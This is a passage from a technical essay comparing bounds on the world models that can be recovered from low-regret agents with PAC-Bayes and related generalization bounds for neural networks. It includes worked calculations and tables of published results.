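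The most likely explanation is that the average covers only the next states that can actually occur, at most five for each combination of state and action. That would also explain why the last column, which makes the same assumption, fits most of the rows so well. Always predicting 0 would then give an average error of at least 0.2, and every agent in the experiment does better than that. A stronger baseline, which requires knowing which five next states are possible, gives each of them a probability of 0.2. If the true probabilities were a random split of 1 into five parts, with all splits equally likely, this baseline would be off by 0.13 on average (own calculation). That is better than the models recovered from agents with 500 steps of training, but clearly worse than those from agents with 5,000.

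Richens and colleagues also plot the error against the greatest goal depth at which each agent's average regret was no more than 0.04. The error falls roughly as 1/√n, like the theorem's bound, but this trend comes from comparing agents with different amounts of training. More training makes an agent's estimates more accurate and also lets it handle deeper goals, so the error would fall as depth rises in any case. For an agent with a fixed amount of training, the error levels off as the goals get deeper. The theorem implies nothing about either pattern, since it covers only agents whose regret is below 1 on every goal.

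The formula would have given a reasonable bound if its condition had held. For an agent with regret of at most 0.04 on every goal up to depth 49, the bound on the error for a transition with probability 0.2 is 0.083 (own calculation). This is well below the baseline of 0.2 and about two and a half times the average error of 0.034 that Richens and colleagues measured at depth 50 in their best-trained agents.

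### How far the resemblance to neural networks goes

Neural networks were in a similar position before 2017. They did well on new data, but according to *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), the classical bounds on their error were vacuous by orders of magnitude. Dziugaite and Roy point out that the VC dimension of a network is typically at least as large as its number of parameters, so a bound based on it is vacuous unless there are about as many training examples as parameters. On the standard set of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make such a bound vacuous, because each unit is connected to all 784 pixels of an image, giving 56,448 weights against 55,000 training images (own calculation).

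The reason for the failure is also similar. Many of these older bounds are uniform, meaning that they have to hold for every model in a class. *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (2024) explains that a single bad model in the class is enough to ruin such a bound, and that the networks that fit the training data perfectly often include one that does badly on new data. The world-model theorem takes the worst case over goals, so a single lost bet is enough to ruin its bound.

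The bad network, however, is hypothetical. Training could have produced it but didn't, so a bound that depends on the network training actually found might exclude it. The agents really did lose their bets, and examining them more closely won't bring their worst-case regret below 1. A useful guarantee for them has to start from a weaker condition, such as the average regret that Nayebi uses. The effect of a lost bet is also limited, since losing one on the elevator doesn't affect the guarantee for the stairs.

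The extraction algorithm's success is also much less mysterious than generalization in deep networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) argues that a bound can explain that generalization only if it is tight when the parameters far outnumber the training examples. People wanted such a bound because it was puzzling that networks generalized from correct labels when they could also memorize random ones. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, built agents that estimate the transition probabilities and consult the estimates whenever they face a bet, so it isn't surprising that the agents' answers reveal the estimates.

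The experiment is therefore better evidence about the algorithm than about the need for a world model. One example is enough to show that someone can recover a good model despite a worst-case regret of 1, but it doesn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model would have one to recover, which was the question Brooks raised. An agent that learned only by trial and error which actions lead to which goals would be a much harder test.

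The experiment also used a single environment. The ten agents at each training length learned from different records, so the error bars show how much the results vary with the record, but not how much they would vary with another random environment or one designed to be difficult. At 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each combination of state and action about 100 times on average. With a million states and the same five actions, it would need 500 million steps to match that average (own calculation), and it would probably get stuck in some regions and never see others.

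The errors in the table, like regret, can be measured only in a simulated environment. Someone who extracted a model from an agent in a warehouse or on the internet would get a set of probabilities without knowing how far off they were. The bound is meant to limit that error, but one badly lost bet would make it infinite.

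## How PAC-Bayes gave neural networks their first informative bounds

The code-length bound gets worse with every bit in a network's description, and most of the bits in 32-bit weights are unnecessary. If a network recognizes digits equally well whether a certain weight is 0.31 or 0.35, there is no need to record that weight to seven decimal places. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network that draws its weights at random, and they are tighter when the weights can be set less precisely. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) describes PAC-Bayes as the common ingredient of recent nonvacuous guarantees for deep networks.

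### The inequality

Before looking at the data, fix a probability distribution P over all possible settings of the network's weights. This is the prior. Training then produces a second distribution, Q, the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. To classify an image, the randomized network draws a set of weights from Q and uses them, then draws a fresh set for the next image. With m training examples, and with probability at least 1−α, the following holds for every Q at once:

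kl( ê(Q) ‖ e(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/α) ) / m.

- ê(Q) is the randomized network's training error, averaged over the weights it might draw.
- e(Q) is its test error, averaged in the same way. This is the unknown quantity.
- KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence between posterior and prior. For each possible network, take the logarithm of how many times likelier Q makes it than P does, then average over networks from Q. The result is zero if Q and P are the same and grows as they move apart.
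- kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) is the same measure for two biased coins, one landing heads with probability q and the other with probability p.

When the right-hand side is small, the test error must be close to the training error. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, give the inequality in this form. Dziugaite and Roy used an older version that differs only in the small logarithmic term. A computer can find the largest e(Q) that the inequality allows. A cruder version can be solved by hand:

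e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/α)) / 2m ).

This is almost the code-length bound, with KL(Q‖P) in place of K ln 2. Alquier explains PAC-Bayes as extending the argument for a finite list of M candidates to infinitely many by replacing ln M with the KL divergence.

Because the inequality holds for every Q at once, we can search for the Q with the smallest bound and the guarantee still holds. P, however, must not depend on the data used to compute the bound. P and Q are called the "prior" and "posterior", terms from Bayesian statistics, but as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out, P is only a reference distribution, and Q doesn't have to follow from it by Bayes' rule.

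### Why a wide region of good weights costs little

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to a million candidate networks. If the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, KL(Q‖P) is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. If 10,000 of the candidates work equally well and the posterior is uniform over them, the divergence is only ln 100, or 4.6 (own calculation), because it takes less information to specify a good network when more of the candidates are good.

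The same thing happens with continuous weights. Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean w₀ and variance λ, and the posterior is a normal distribution with mean w and variance s. This weight contributes

½ ( ln(λ/s) + (w−w₀)²/λ + s/λ − 1 )

to the KL divergence, and the total is the sum over all weights. A weight that stays at w₀ and tolerates the prior's full spread contributes nothing. A weight that also stays at w₀ but has to be accurate to a hundredth of that spread contributes 4.1. If all 471,000 weights of a small network needed that much accuracy, the total would be 1.9 million, or 35 for each of 55,000 training examples, and the bound would be vacuous (own calculation). So a large number of weights is harmless if few of them need much precision.

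Dziugaite and Roy suspected that this was true of networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Their working hypothesis was that the method finds good solutions only when a relatively large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them.

In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had already trained small networks to minimize the sum of their training error and the KL divergence between posterior and prior, but they did not compute a bound. In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana computed one for networks with two hidden units trained on several hundred examples. They moved each weight in turn to see how far it could go before the training error rose by, for example, one percentage point, and used that distance to set the weight's variance. This method doesn't scale to large networks,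 where moving almost any single weight has a negligible effect, so the test can't identify which weights matter.

### The 2017 experiment

Dziugaite and Roy got around this by using gradient descent to find the variances. They worked on the two-way digit task described earlier, built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their procedure had five steps.

1. Train a network as usual, for 20 passes through the 55,000 training images.
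2. Turn it into a randomized network. Each weight becomes a normal distribution centered on its trained value, with a variance that initially equals the weight's absolute value.
3. Choose a prior centered on the random weights the network had before training. This is allowed because those weights don't depend on the data. All weights share one prior variance λ.
4. Run 200,000 further steps of gradient descent on the means, the variances and λ. The quantity to minimize is now the bound itself, using the cruder version of the inequality and a smooth substitute for the training error.
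5. Draw 150,000 networks from the final posterior to estimate its training error, add a small margin for sampling error, and compute the bound from the kl version of the inequality.

The prior may not depend on the data, so the choice of λ needs some care. Dziugaite and Roy restricted λ to a fixed list of values and divided the permitted failure probability among them, as Nowak's proof divides it among candidate models. This adds very little to the bound.

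The table gives their results. The last row is for a network trained on random labels.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, ordinary network | Training error, randomized | Test error, randomized | KL divergence | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
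| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135% |

For the first network, the right-hand side of the inequality is about 0.094, so with a training error of 0.028 it allows a test error of at most 0.161, as in the table (own calculation). All six bounds for networks with real labels are informative because they are below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. The KL divergence of 5,144 is equivalent to about 7,400 bits, whereas storing the weights at 32 bits each takes 15 million bits (own calculation).

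The bound also distinguishes the two networks that the code-length bound could not. The KL divergence is 39 times as large for random labels as for true labels, because the weights have to be set precisely to memorize arbitrary answers. This makes the bound for random labels vacuous. A posterior equal to the prior would have given a better bound of about 51% (own calculation), with a training error near 50% and a KL divergence of zero. Dziugaite and Roy note that the optimization should ideally have raised the training error to nearly 50%, but it stopped at 11%.

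The bound grows much more slowly than the network. The largest network has five times as many weights as the first in the table, and its bound is 22.3%, compared with 16.1%. The best known upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks range from 26 million to 187 million, or about 470 to 3,400 times the number of training images (own calculation).

Dziugaite and Roy also tested a bound based on the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. With the usual random starting weights, the bound was vacuous before training began. With much smaller starting weights, it became vacuous during the first pass through the data, before the network did appreciably better than chance. When they penalized large path norms during training, the bound fell below 1 only if the penalty was so heavy that the training error stayed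 at 20% or 30%, and even then the bound was no better than the 50% error of guessing.

Dziugaite and Roy got much better bounds by centering the prior on the random starting weights than by centering it on zero. Reordering the 600 hidden units, together with their connections, doesn't change what a network does. A prior centered on zero gives every ordering the same probability, so a posterior that settles on one of them can add up to ln(600!), or about 3,240, to the KL divergence (own calculation). A prior centered on the starting weights already favors one ordering, and training seems to preserve much of it.

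### What Dziugaite and Roy gave up

The guarantee applies to the randomized network, whose test error is 3.4%, not to the ordinary one, whose test error is 1.8%. It bounds only the average error over the weights the randomized network might draw, so it doesn't guarantee a low error for any particular set of weights, including the original ones.

Some evidence suggests that the original network belongs to the good region. Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 sets of weights from each posterior. For the networks trained on real labels, every draw was further from the posterior's center than the original weights were, measured relative to the variances. With random labels, the optimization moved the weights a long way. These results fit the hypothesis that ordinary training ends up inside a wide region of good solutions, but they don't guarantee anything about the original network. Dziugaite and Roy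 expected that such a guarantee might require additional structure.

They also changed the training objective. The network with the 16.1% bound came from 200,000 steps of minimizing that bound, which is not how networks are normally trained for use.

A hold-out bound is easier to compute than the PAC-Bayes bound and much tighter. With 10,000 held-out images, it is only about half a percentage point above the measured error, so it comes to roughly 3% where PAC-Bayes gives 16%. But PAC-Bayes needs only the training images, and it connects the guarantee to a property of the solution, the width of the region around it. Dziugaite and Roy claimed to have demonstrated nontrivial generalization. They did not claim to have entirely explained its magnitude.

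### The record on image tasks

The 2017 figures are now only of historical interest. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained randomized networks to minimize PAC-Bayes bounds from the start, on the harder task of telling all ten digits apart, where guessing is wrong 90% of the time. With a prior centered on random starting weights, their best bound on the error rate was 21.7%, for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Most of the improvement does not seem to come from their new training objectives, since essentially the 2017 objective gave 22.8% when they reran it on the same network. They credit their training strategy as well as the formulas.

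The network with the 21.7% bound was still randomized, and its test error was 5.1%, compared with 0.9% for the same design trained in the ordinary way. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL divergence during training, the test error fell to 3.1% but the bound rose to 28.2%. A network that can move further from its prior fits the data better but has a weaker guarantee.

Learning the prior from part of the training data lowered the bounds much more. With a prior learned from half the images, the bound on the ten-digit task fell to 1.55%, against a test error of 1.0%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, a 15-layer network with a prior learned from 70% of the images had a bound of 16.7% and a test error of 14.8%.

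Without data-dependent priors, progress has been slow. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) derived tighter formulas and a better training objective. Their bound for a fully connected network on the ten digits was 31.5%, compared with the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached with a network of the same design. On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues reached 73.8%. They call their bounds the first nonvacuous ones for neural networks on that task, but this can be true only among priors that ignore the data, because a data-dependent prior had already given a bound of 16.7% in 2020.

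Their 73.8% bound is for a network of fewer than 10,000 weights, and a network with 316,000 weights had a bound of 75.8%. For still larger models, the optimization left the posterior at the prior, with a KL divergence of zero, because moving away from the starting weights raised the bound by more than the better fit lowered it. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the KL divergence growing with the number of weights, even when the network effectively uses far fewer dimensions. The 2017 results look better on this point, but they are for an easier task.

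Two works from 2026 address the complaint that the guarantee covers a different network from the original. One of them, *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026), keeps the original network unchanged and trains a simpler stand-in, for which PAC-Bayes or another method gives a good bound. It then measures how often the two networks disagree on a set of extra, unlabeled images. The original can be wrong only where the stand-in is wrong or the two disagree, so adding an upper limit on the disagreement rate to the stand-in's bound gives a bound for the original. This bound is larger than the stand-in's own.

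In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a bound without a prior or a posterior. They split the training data into five parts and train a network on each combination of four. On the part left out, they measure the error of a simple classifier, which gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbors in the network's last hidden layer, and how often this classifier disagrees with the network. They then use unlabeled images to measure how often the network disagrees with one trained on all the data. Upper limits on these three rates add up to a bound on the error of the network trained on all the data. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the bound is 8 percentage points above the test error.

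Göring and colleagues' method is close to a hold-out bound. Measuring each partly trained network's error directly on the omitted images would give a number at least as good as going through the neighbors (own reasoning). The neighbor step is useful for diagnosis because it shows whether the network's internal representation separates the classes.

| Work | Images | Prior | Bound | Error from guessing |
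|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | Digits, two groups | Random starting weights | 16.1% | 50% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020 | Digits, ten classes | Random starting weights | 21.7% | 90% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020 | Digits, ten classes | Learned from half the data | 1.55% | 90% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | Learned from 70% of the data | 16.7% | 90% |
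| García-Pérez and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | Random starting weights | 73.8% | 90% |
| Göring and colleagues, 2026 | Digits, ten classes | None | 2.6% | 90% |
| Göring and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | None | 12.4% | 90% |
| Göring and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | None | 44.6% | 99% |

### Optimizing the bound for an agent

The argument about wide regions counts against using the same approach to tighten the world-model theorem. The PAC-Bayes bound improves when many settings of a network's weights do equally well, because the KL divergence is then small. But when many estimates of the elevator's reliability do equally well on a courier's goals, we can infer little from the courier's success about which estimate the courier holds, so the world-model bound gets worse.

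Searching for the best bound is more promising. The theorem gives a separate bound for every goal depth, and the regret δ usually rises with depth, so an intermediate depth may give the smallest bound. Suppose the courier, who thinks the elevator works 65% of the time when it really works 70% of the time, bets on whether at most r of N attempts will succeed. The table gives the largest regret over all thresholds r and the resulting bound, 1/(2√(N(1−δ))) (own calculation).

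| Trials N | Goal depth | Largest regret on these bets | Bound on the model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0 | 0.158 |
| 20 | 41 | 0.36 | 0.139 |
| 50 | 101 | 0.54 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.81 | 0.113 |
| 200 | 401 | 0.92 | 0.126 |

The best of these bounds is 0.104, at 50 trials, while the courier's actual error is 0.05. The deepest goals give a bound of 0.126, and much deeper ones would make it vacuous.

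We can take the smallest bound in the table without adding a penalty for the choice. A PAC-Bayes bound includes the KL divergence because an unlucky sample can mislead anyone who chooses Q after seeing the data. The world-model theorem involves no sample, so its bounds for all depths hold at once. But computing the regret column requires knowing that the elevator works 70% of the time.

Dziugaite and Roy also adjusted the network. Someone could similarly improve an agent's bound by training it until its regret on the bets was low. But that would amount to teaching the agent the transition probabilities, so the result would no longer show whether an agent trained only to reach its goals has to learn them.

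## Exact calculation in place of convenient inequalities

Dziugaite and Roy trained their networks on a simplified version of the PAC-Bayes inequality but computed their final bounds from the exact one. If they had used the simplified version for both, their first network's bound would have been 24.5% instead of 16.1% (own calculation). The proof of the world-model theorem ends with a simplification of the same kind, which loosens its bound even more.

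### Solving the kl inequality numerically

The PAC-Bayes inequality bounds kl(ê‖e), which compares the training error ê with the test error e, by a complexity term b. We can turn this into a bound on e with Pinsker's inequality, kl(ê‖e) ≥ 2(e−ê)², which gives e ≤ ê + √(b/2). Or we can solve for the bound numerically. The kl term grows as e rises from ê towards 1, so a program can find where it reaches b by repeatedly halving an interval. Twenty halvings give the bound to six decimal places.

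Alquier also gives a third option, Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound e ≤ ê + √(2êb) + 2b. The table compares the three, using my own calculations.

| Training error ê | Complexity term b | Pinsker | Tolstikhin and Seldin | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.095 |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.254 | 0.307 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.724 | 1.016 | 0.713 |

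Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact when a model's error rate is 1/2, but it is loose when the error rate is low, so it weakens bounds most for good networks, which have low error rates. The number of mistakes on a fixed number of examples varies most at an error rate of 1/2, and Pinsker's inequality allows for that much variation at every error rate.

The difference is largest when the training error is zero. Pinsker's bound then shrinks as 1/√m, while the other two shrink as 1/m. Alquier stresses this point because deep networks can usually classify their training data perfectly.

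For a single model fixed in advance, the exact calculation is easy to do by hand. A model with test error e makes no mistakes on m examples with probability (1−e)^m. If we assign a model of K bits α·2^(−K) of the permitted failure probability, as in the code-length bound, and it makes no training errors, then e ≤ 1 − (α·2^(−K))^(1/m). With 60,000 images, this bound is below 1/2 for descriptions of up to about 59,996 bits, or roughly one bit per image. With the formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, the limit was only about 43,000 bits (own calculation).

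Alquier reports that replacing kl with another function apparently cannot reduce the PAC-Bayes bound on average, except in its small logarithmic term. His tutorial's printed definition of the inverse of kl has its two arguments swapped, although the theorem before it is correct. Code that followed this definition would give a test error bound of zero for any network with no training errors.

### The exact limits on a transition probability

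Richens and colleagues' proof also contains an exact constraint, which they then relax. If F(r) is the chance of at most r successes in N trials, an agent with a regret of at most δ declares "at most r" only if F(r) ≥ (1−δ)/(2−δ), and "more than r" only if F(r) ≤ 1/(2−δ). F(r) falls as the transition probability P rises, so the first condition sets an upper limit on P and the second sets a lower limit. A computer can find both limits by bisection, as with the kl inequality.

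Suppose an agent with a regret of at most 0.04 faces bets on 25 trials, at depth 51, and first declares "at most r" at r = 13. Then F(13) is at least 0.490, so P is at most 0.542. The agent declared "more than 12", so F(12) is at most 0.510 and P is at least 0.497. The published formula allows anything from 0.419 to 0.619. It would need a depth of about 1,050 to guarantee an error of at most 0.022, half the width of the exact range (own calculation).

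With 25 trials and P near 1/2, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the switch is within about 2.6 successes of the mean. But an agent with no regret switches at the median, and Richens and colleagues note that the median of a binomial count is within one success of its mean.

Their second formula, for small regret and deep goals, avoids Chebyshev's inequality but isn't much better at this depth. As printed, it gives 0.123 in this example. The last line of the derivation seems to double one term by mistake, and correcting this gives 0.073 (own calculation).

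The table shows the range of P for other regrets, with the same 25 trials and the same switch at 13 (own calculation).

| Largest regret | Published formula | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 to 0.63 | 0.49 to 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.65 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 to 0.78 | 0.37 to 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 to 0.95 | 0.28 to 0.75 |

An agent with a regret of 0.99 may bet on a side that wins about 1% of the time. Chebyshev's inequality allows an event that rare to be ten standard deviations from the mean, but for a binomial count the distance is only about 2.3 standard deviations. The theorem's factor of 1/(1−δ), which makes the bound grow without limit as the regret δ approaches 1, therefore comes mostly from using Chebyshev's inequality.

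For the courier who thinks the elevator works 65% of the time when it actually works 70% of the time, going from 100 trials to 200 worsened the formula's error bound from 0.113 to 0.126. The exact calculation gives the same range both times, about 0.60 to 0.70 (own calculation). The midpoint of that range is off by 0.05, which is the courier's actual error.

### Bets on neighboring counts

*World Models in Pieces* contains a proof that avoids the problem by changing the bets. The agent chooses between "exactly r successes" and "exactly r+1 successes" in N trials. The second outcome is (N−r)P / ((r+1)(1−P)) times as likely as the first, so the agent's choice gives a limit on P that anyone can solve for by hand. For a regret below 0.5, the error is at most

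1/(2(N+1)(1−2δ)) + δP(1−P)/(1−2δ).

With 25 trials, a regret of 0.04 and P = 1/2, this bound is 0.032, about a third of the one from Chebyshev's inequality. But the second term doesn't depend on N, so the bound never falls below 0.011. The older formula is therefore better beyond about 2,100 trials. With a regret of 0.2, the older formula is better beyond about 22 trials (own calculation).

The limit exists because neighboring counts near the mean are always about equally likely. If an elevator works half the time, a success count equal to 51% of the trials and the next higher count differ in likelihood by about 4%, whether there are a thousand trials or a million. An agent with a regret of 0.04 can therefore be wrong by about one percentage point at any depth. "At most" and "more than" bets avoid this limit because the same error in P moves their chances further apart as the number of trials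 grows.

The certification algorithm also takes the true probability as input and compares it with the limits from the agent's choices. It can therefore check an agent in a simulator, but it can't certify a transition whose probability nobody knows.

### Agents that choose at random

Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that their regret is below 1/2. A coin toss can reach a regret of 1/2.

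A randomized agent may pick the worse side of a bet some of the time, so the proof looks at how often it picks each side. If the better side wins with probability F, a regret of at most δ forces the agent to choose that side with probability at least

((2−δ)F − 1) / (2F − 1).

With δ = 0.2 and F = 0.7, this is 0.65. The minimum exceeds 1/2 whenever F is greater than 1/(2(1−δ)), or 0.625 in this case. So if the agent is equally likely to pick either side, neither side can be much better than the other. The outsider looks for the last threshold at which the agent is at least as likely to declare "more than" as "at most". Cifuentes then uses Bernstein's inequality, which is tighter than Chebyshev's for rare events, to show that this threshold is close to the mean. The bound is

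√(2P(1−P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1−δ)/(1−2δ) ).

For 25 trials, a regret of 0.04 and P = 1/2, the bound is 0.181 for a randomized agent, compared with 0.102 for a deterministic one. Cifuentes thinks it reasonable that the bound is worse for randomized agents, since a randomized strategy often succeeds with less understanding. For example, when testing whether a number is prime, the randomized Miller–Rabin test relies on well-known facts about remainders, while the deterministic AKS algorithm depends on much deeper theory.

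At low regret, however, randomness barely widens the range for P when it is calculated exactly. The limits on F(r) move from 0.490 and 0.510 to 0.479 and 0.521, but the half-width of the range for P rises only from 0.022 to 0.025. The effect grows with regret, and at a regret of 0.2 the half-width is about 0.050 with randomness and 0.034 without it (own calculation).

These figures assume that the outsider knows the agent's probabilities. Someone who sees only the agent's actions would have to offer each bet many times to estimate them, especially near the switch, where the agent is almost equally likely to choose either side.

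### Agents that cannot see where they are

Cifuentes then extends the result to agents that receive only an observation, which may not reveal the true state. He treats randomized agents first because randomness can be essential when information is missing. Suppose two rooms look identical, and an agent has to take one action in the first and a different action in the second to reach a third. If the agent follows a fixed rule that depends only on what it currently sees, it takes the same action in both rooms and never reaches the third, but if it acts at random, it eventually does.

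The error bound for partly observed environments is the same as for randomized agents in fully observed environments. An agent that moves at random after its first declaration is as likely to win as one that can see everything.

Cifuentes calls one consequence of this "somewhat counterintuitive". Even if every state looks the same to an agent, so that it can never tell where it is, the theorem still implies that low regret on every goal reveals all the transition probabilities. A blindfolded courier, for example, would have to predict correctly whether the elevator will work often or rarely, then move around the building until the outcome is settled.

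Cifuentes explains the result partly by the fact that the bets refer to the true states, so the agent can win without knowing it has won. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probability. A time penalty might also make the theorem false, since wandering would no longer be optimal. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions one could recover from goals about observations.

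The theorem assumes the agent is competent, but it's hard to see how a blindfolded courier could have become competent. Experience wouldn't help unless someone told the courier what had happened.

### Goals with only two alternatives

Cifuentes' third result needs much simpler goals. He calls the number of alternative sequences in a goal its width, so a bet on ten trials has width 1,024, one for each order of successes and failures. He shows that goals of width 2, which offer a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. The number of goals up to depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, but the number the proof uses is proportional to n.

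An agent with no regret that has to choose between r successes in a row and n failures in a row picks the successes if P^r > (1−P)^n, or equivalently if ln(1−P)/ln P > r/n. Varying r in steps of 1 therefore locates this ratio to within 1/n, and a regret of δ adds at most about |ln(1−δ)|/n on either side. The range for the ratio then gives a range for P.

This conversion is where the proof loses precision. When P is small, a small change in the ratio corresponds to a much larger change in P, and the proof applies the worst case to every P. The bound on the error is

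3 ln( (1+n(1−δ))/(1−δ) ) × (1+|ln(1−δ)|) / n,

for goals of depth 6n+1 and a regret below 1/2. Cifuentes' last line has |ln(1−δ)|/n inside the second bracket, but this appears to divide by n twice, so the formula here follows the preceding step of his proof.

With n = 8 (depth 49) and a regret of 0.04, the formula gives a useless bound of 0.86. At P = 1/2, P changes by only about 0.17 times as much as the ratio, but the proof allows for 6.6 times as much. The exact calculation shows that if an agent switches from successes to failures at r = 8, P must lie between 0.476 and 0.501 (own calculation).

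| Bets, with regret 0.04 and P near 1/2 | How the published bound shrinks | Published bound at depth 49 or 51 | Half-width of the exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most r, or more than r | 1/√n | 0.102 | 0.022 |
| The same, randomized agent | 1/√n | 0.181 | 0.025 |
| Exactly r, or exactly r+1 | 1/n, down to a fixed limit | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| Run of successes, or run of failures | (log n)/n | 0.86 | 0.013 |

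The runs have the worst formula but the narrowest exact range (own calculation), partly because low regret on runs is a much stronger condition than low regret on counts. The courier who believes 65% has a regret of 0.999999 on runs of up to 100 and 0.81 on counts of 100 trials. Even so, the exact calculation from the runs puts the elevator between 0.60 and 0.70 (own calculation), the same range as from the counts.

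This may matter for the agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment, which faced bets on runs and had a reported worst-case regret of 1. Any bet on a possible outcome has some chance of winning, so its regret is below 1. Some of the reported 1s may therefore be rounded from values like 0.999999, and an exact calculation from the unrounded regrets could still limit some of the transition probabilities. It would give no limit wherever an agent bet on something impossible.

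### Better rates and worse constants

As n grows, (log n)/n eventually becomes much smaller than 1/√n, and Cifuentes calls his result "a clear improvement". But for a regret of 0.2, his bound becomes tighter than the 2025 one only at a depth of about 40,000. For a regret of 0.04, that depth rises to about 51,000, or about 56,000 with the correction (own calculation).

The same thing happens with generalization bounds. Alquier compares an early PAC-Bayes bound by David McAllester, which includes a term in ln m, with a later version in which ln m becomes ln ln m. The later version is tighter when the training set is large enough, but it also multiplies the KL divergence by e, or about 2.72. Alquier warns that McAllester's bound can be better on small samples because its constants are smaller. It is still better at 55,000 images for Dziugaite and Roy's first network, which has a KL divergence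 of 5,144. McAllester's bound adds 0.22 to the training error there, and the later version adds 0.38. If the KL divergence stayed the same, the later version would need more than 10^1,500 training images to be as tight as McAllester's (own calculation).

Agents may be unable to reach the depth at which the better rate gives a tighter bound. *World Models in Pieces* proves that, for any regret limit below 1, an imperfect deterministic agent that responds only to the current state and the goal will exceed the limit on some goal, possibly a very deep one. A rate that holds the regret fixed while the depth grows indefinitely therefore describes only perfect agents of this kind. An imperfect one has to be judged at the depths it can handle, where the constants can matter more than the rate.

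## Measured quantities in place of worst-case assumptions

Exact calculation gives a stronger conclusion from an agent's regret, but it still starts from the largest regret over a set of bets. Bounds for neural networks had a similar weakness. Many were based on worst-case assumptions about how a network's layers act together, so some researchers measured the layers' combined behavior in practice.

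### Replacing layer norms with measurements

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix. The matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input, and many bounds grow with the product of all the layers' spectral norms. A network can stretch an input that much only if each layer's output points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens. The norms are typically 2 or 3, so the product still grows at least as fast as 2^D for a network of D layers.

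*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) replaces the product with quantities measured on the training images. These include the size of each layer's output, how strongly each layer responds to small changes in earlier ones, and how close each unit's input comes to zero. The units in these networks output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on, so a little noise in the weights can switch a unit on or off if its input is near zero. When all these quantities are favorable, noise in the weights barely changes the network's output.

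Measurements on training images don't guarantee anything about new images, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that assuming they do would be cheating. They instead prove, one layer at a time, that the favorable conditions measured on training images also hold on most new images. Once the conditions hold for the early layers, noise can't disturb the next layer much on those images, so its conditions carry over too. Each step adds to the bound, which is therefore proportional to the depth D, but the guarantee covers the original network, whereas Dziugaite and Roy's bounds covered only a randomized version.

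For networks with 40 units per layer, trained on the MNIST digits, most of the measured terms lay between 1 and 100 and grew with depth D as 1.57^D. The corresponding product of spectral norms could be as large as 1,000 or even 100,000, and grew as 2.15^D. In shallower networks, the complete bound was still orders of magnitude larger than earlier bounds, and it was smaller than them only at a depth of 28 layers.

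The unit inputs caused this, because the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest of them, and among all the units and training images, a few inputs are almost exactly zero. Leaving out the 5% of images with the smallest inputs would shrink the bound by orders of magnitude, but Nagarajan and Kolter point out that the resulting bound doesn't hold. Even replacing the smallest input with the median would not make the bound informative. For eight layers and 60,000 images, the median gives a term about 20 times the distance the weights moved in training, before constants and logarithms (own calculation).

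A single extreme value spoils this bound, just as a single lost bet spoils the world-model bound. But for agents, Nayebi found a proof that still holds when some bets are lost.

### What average regret reveals

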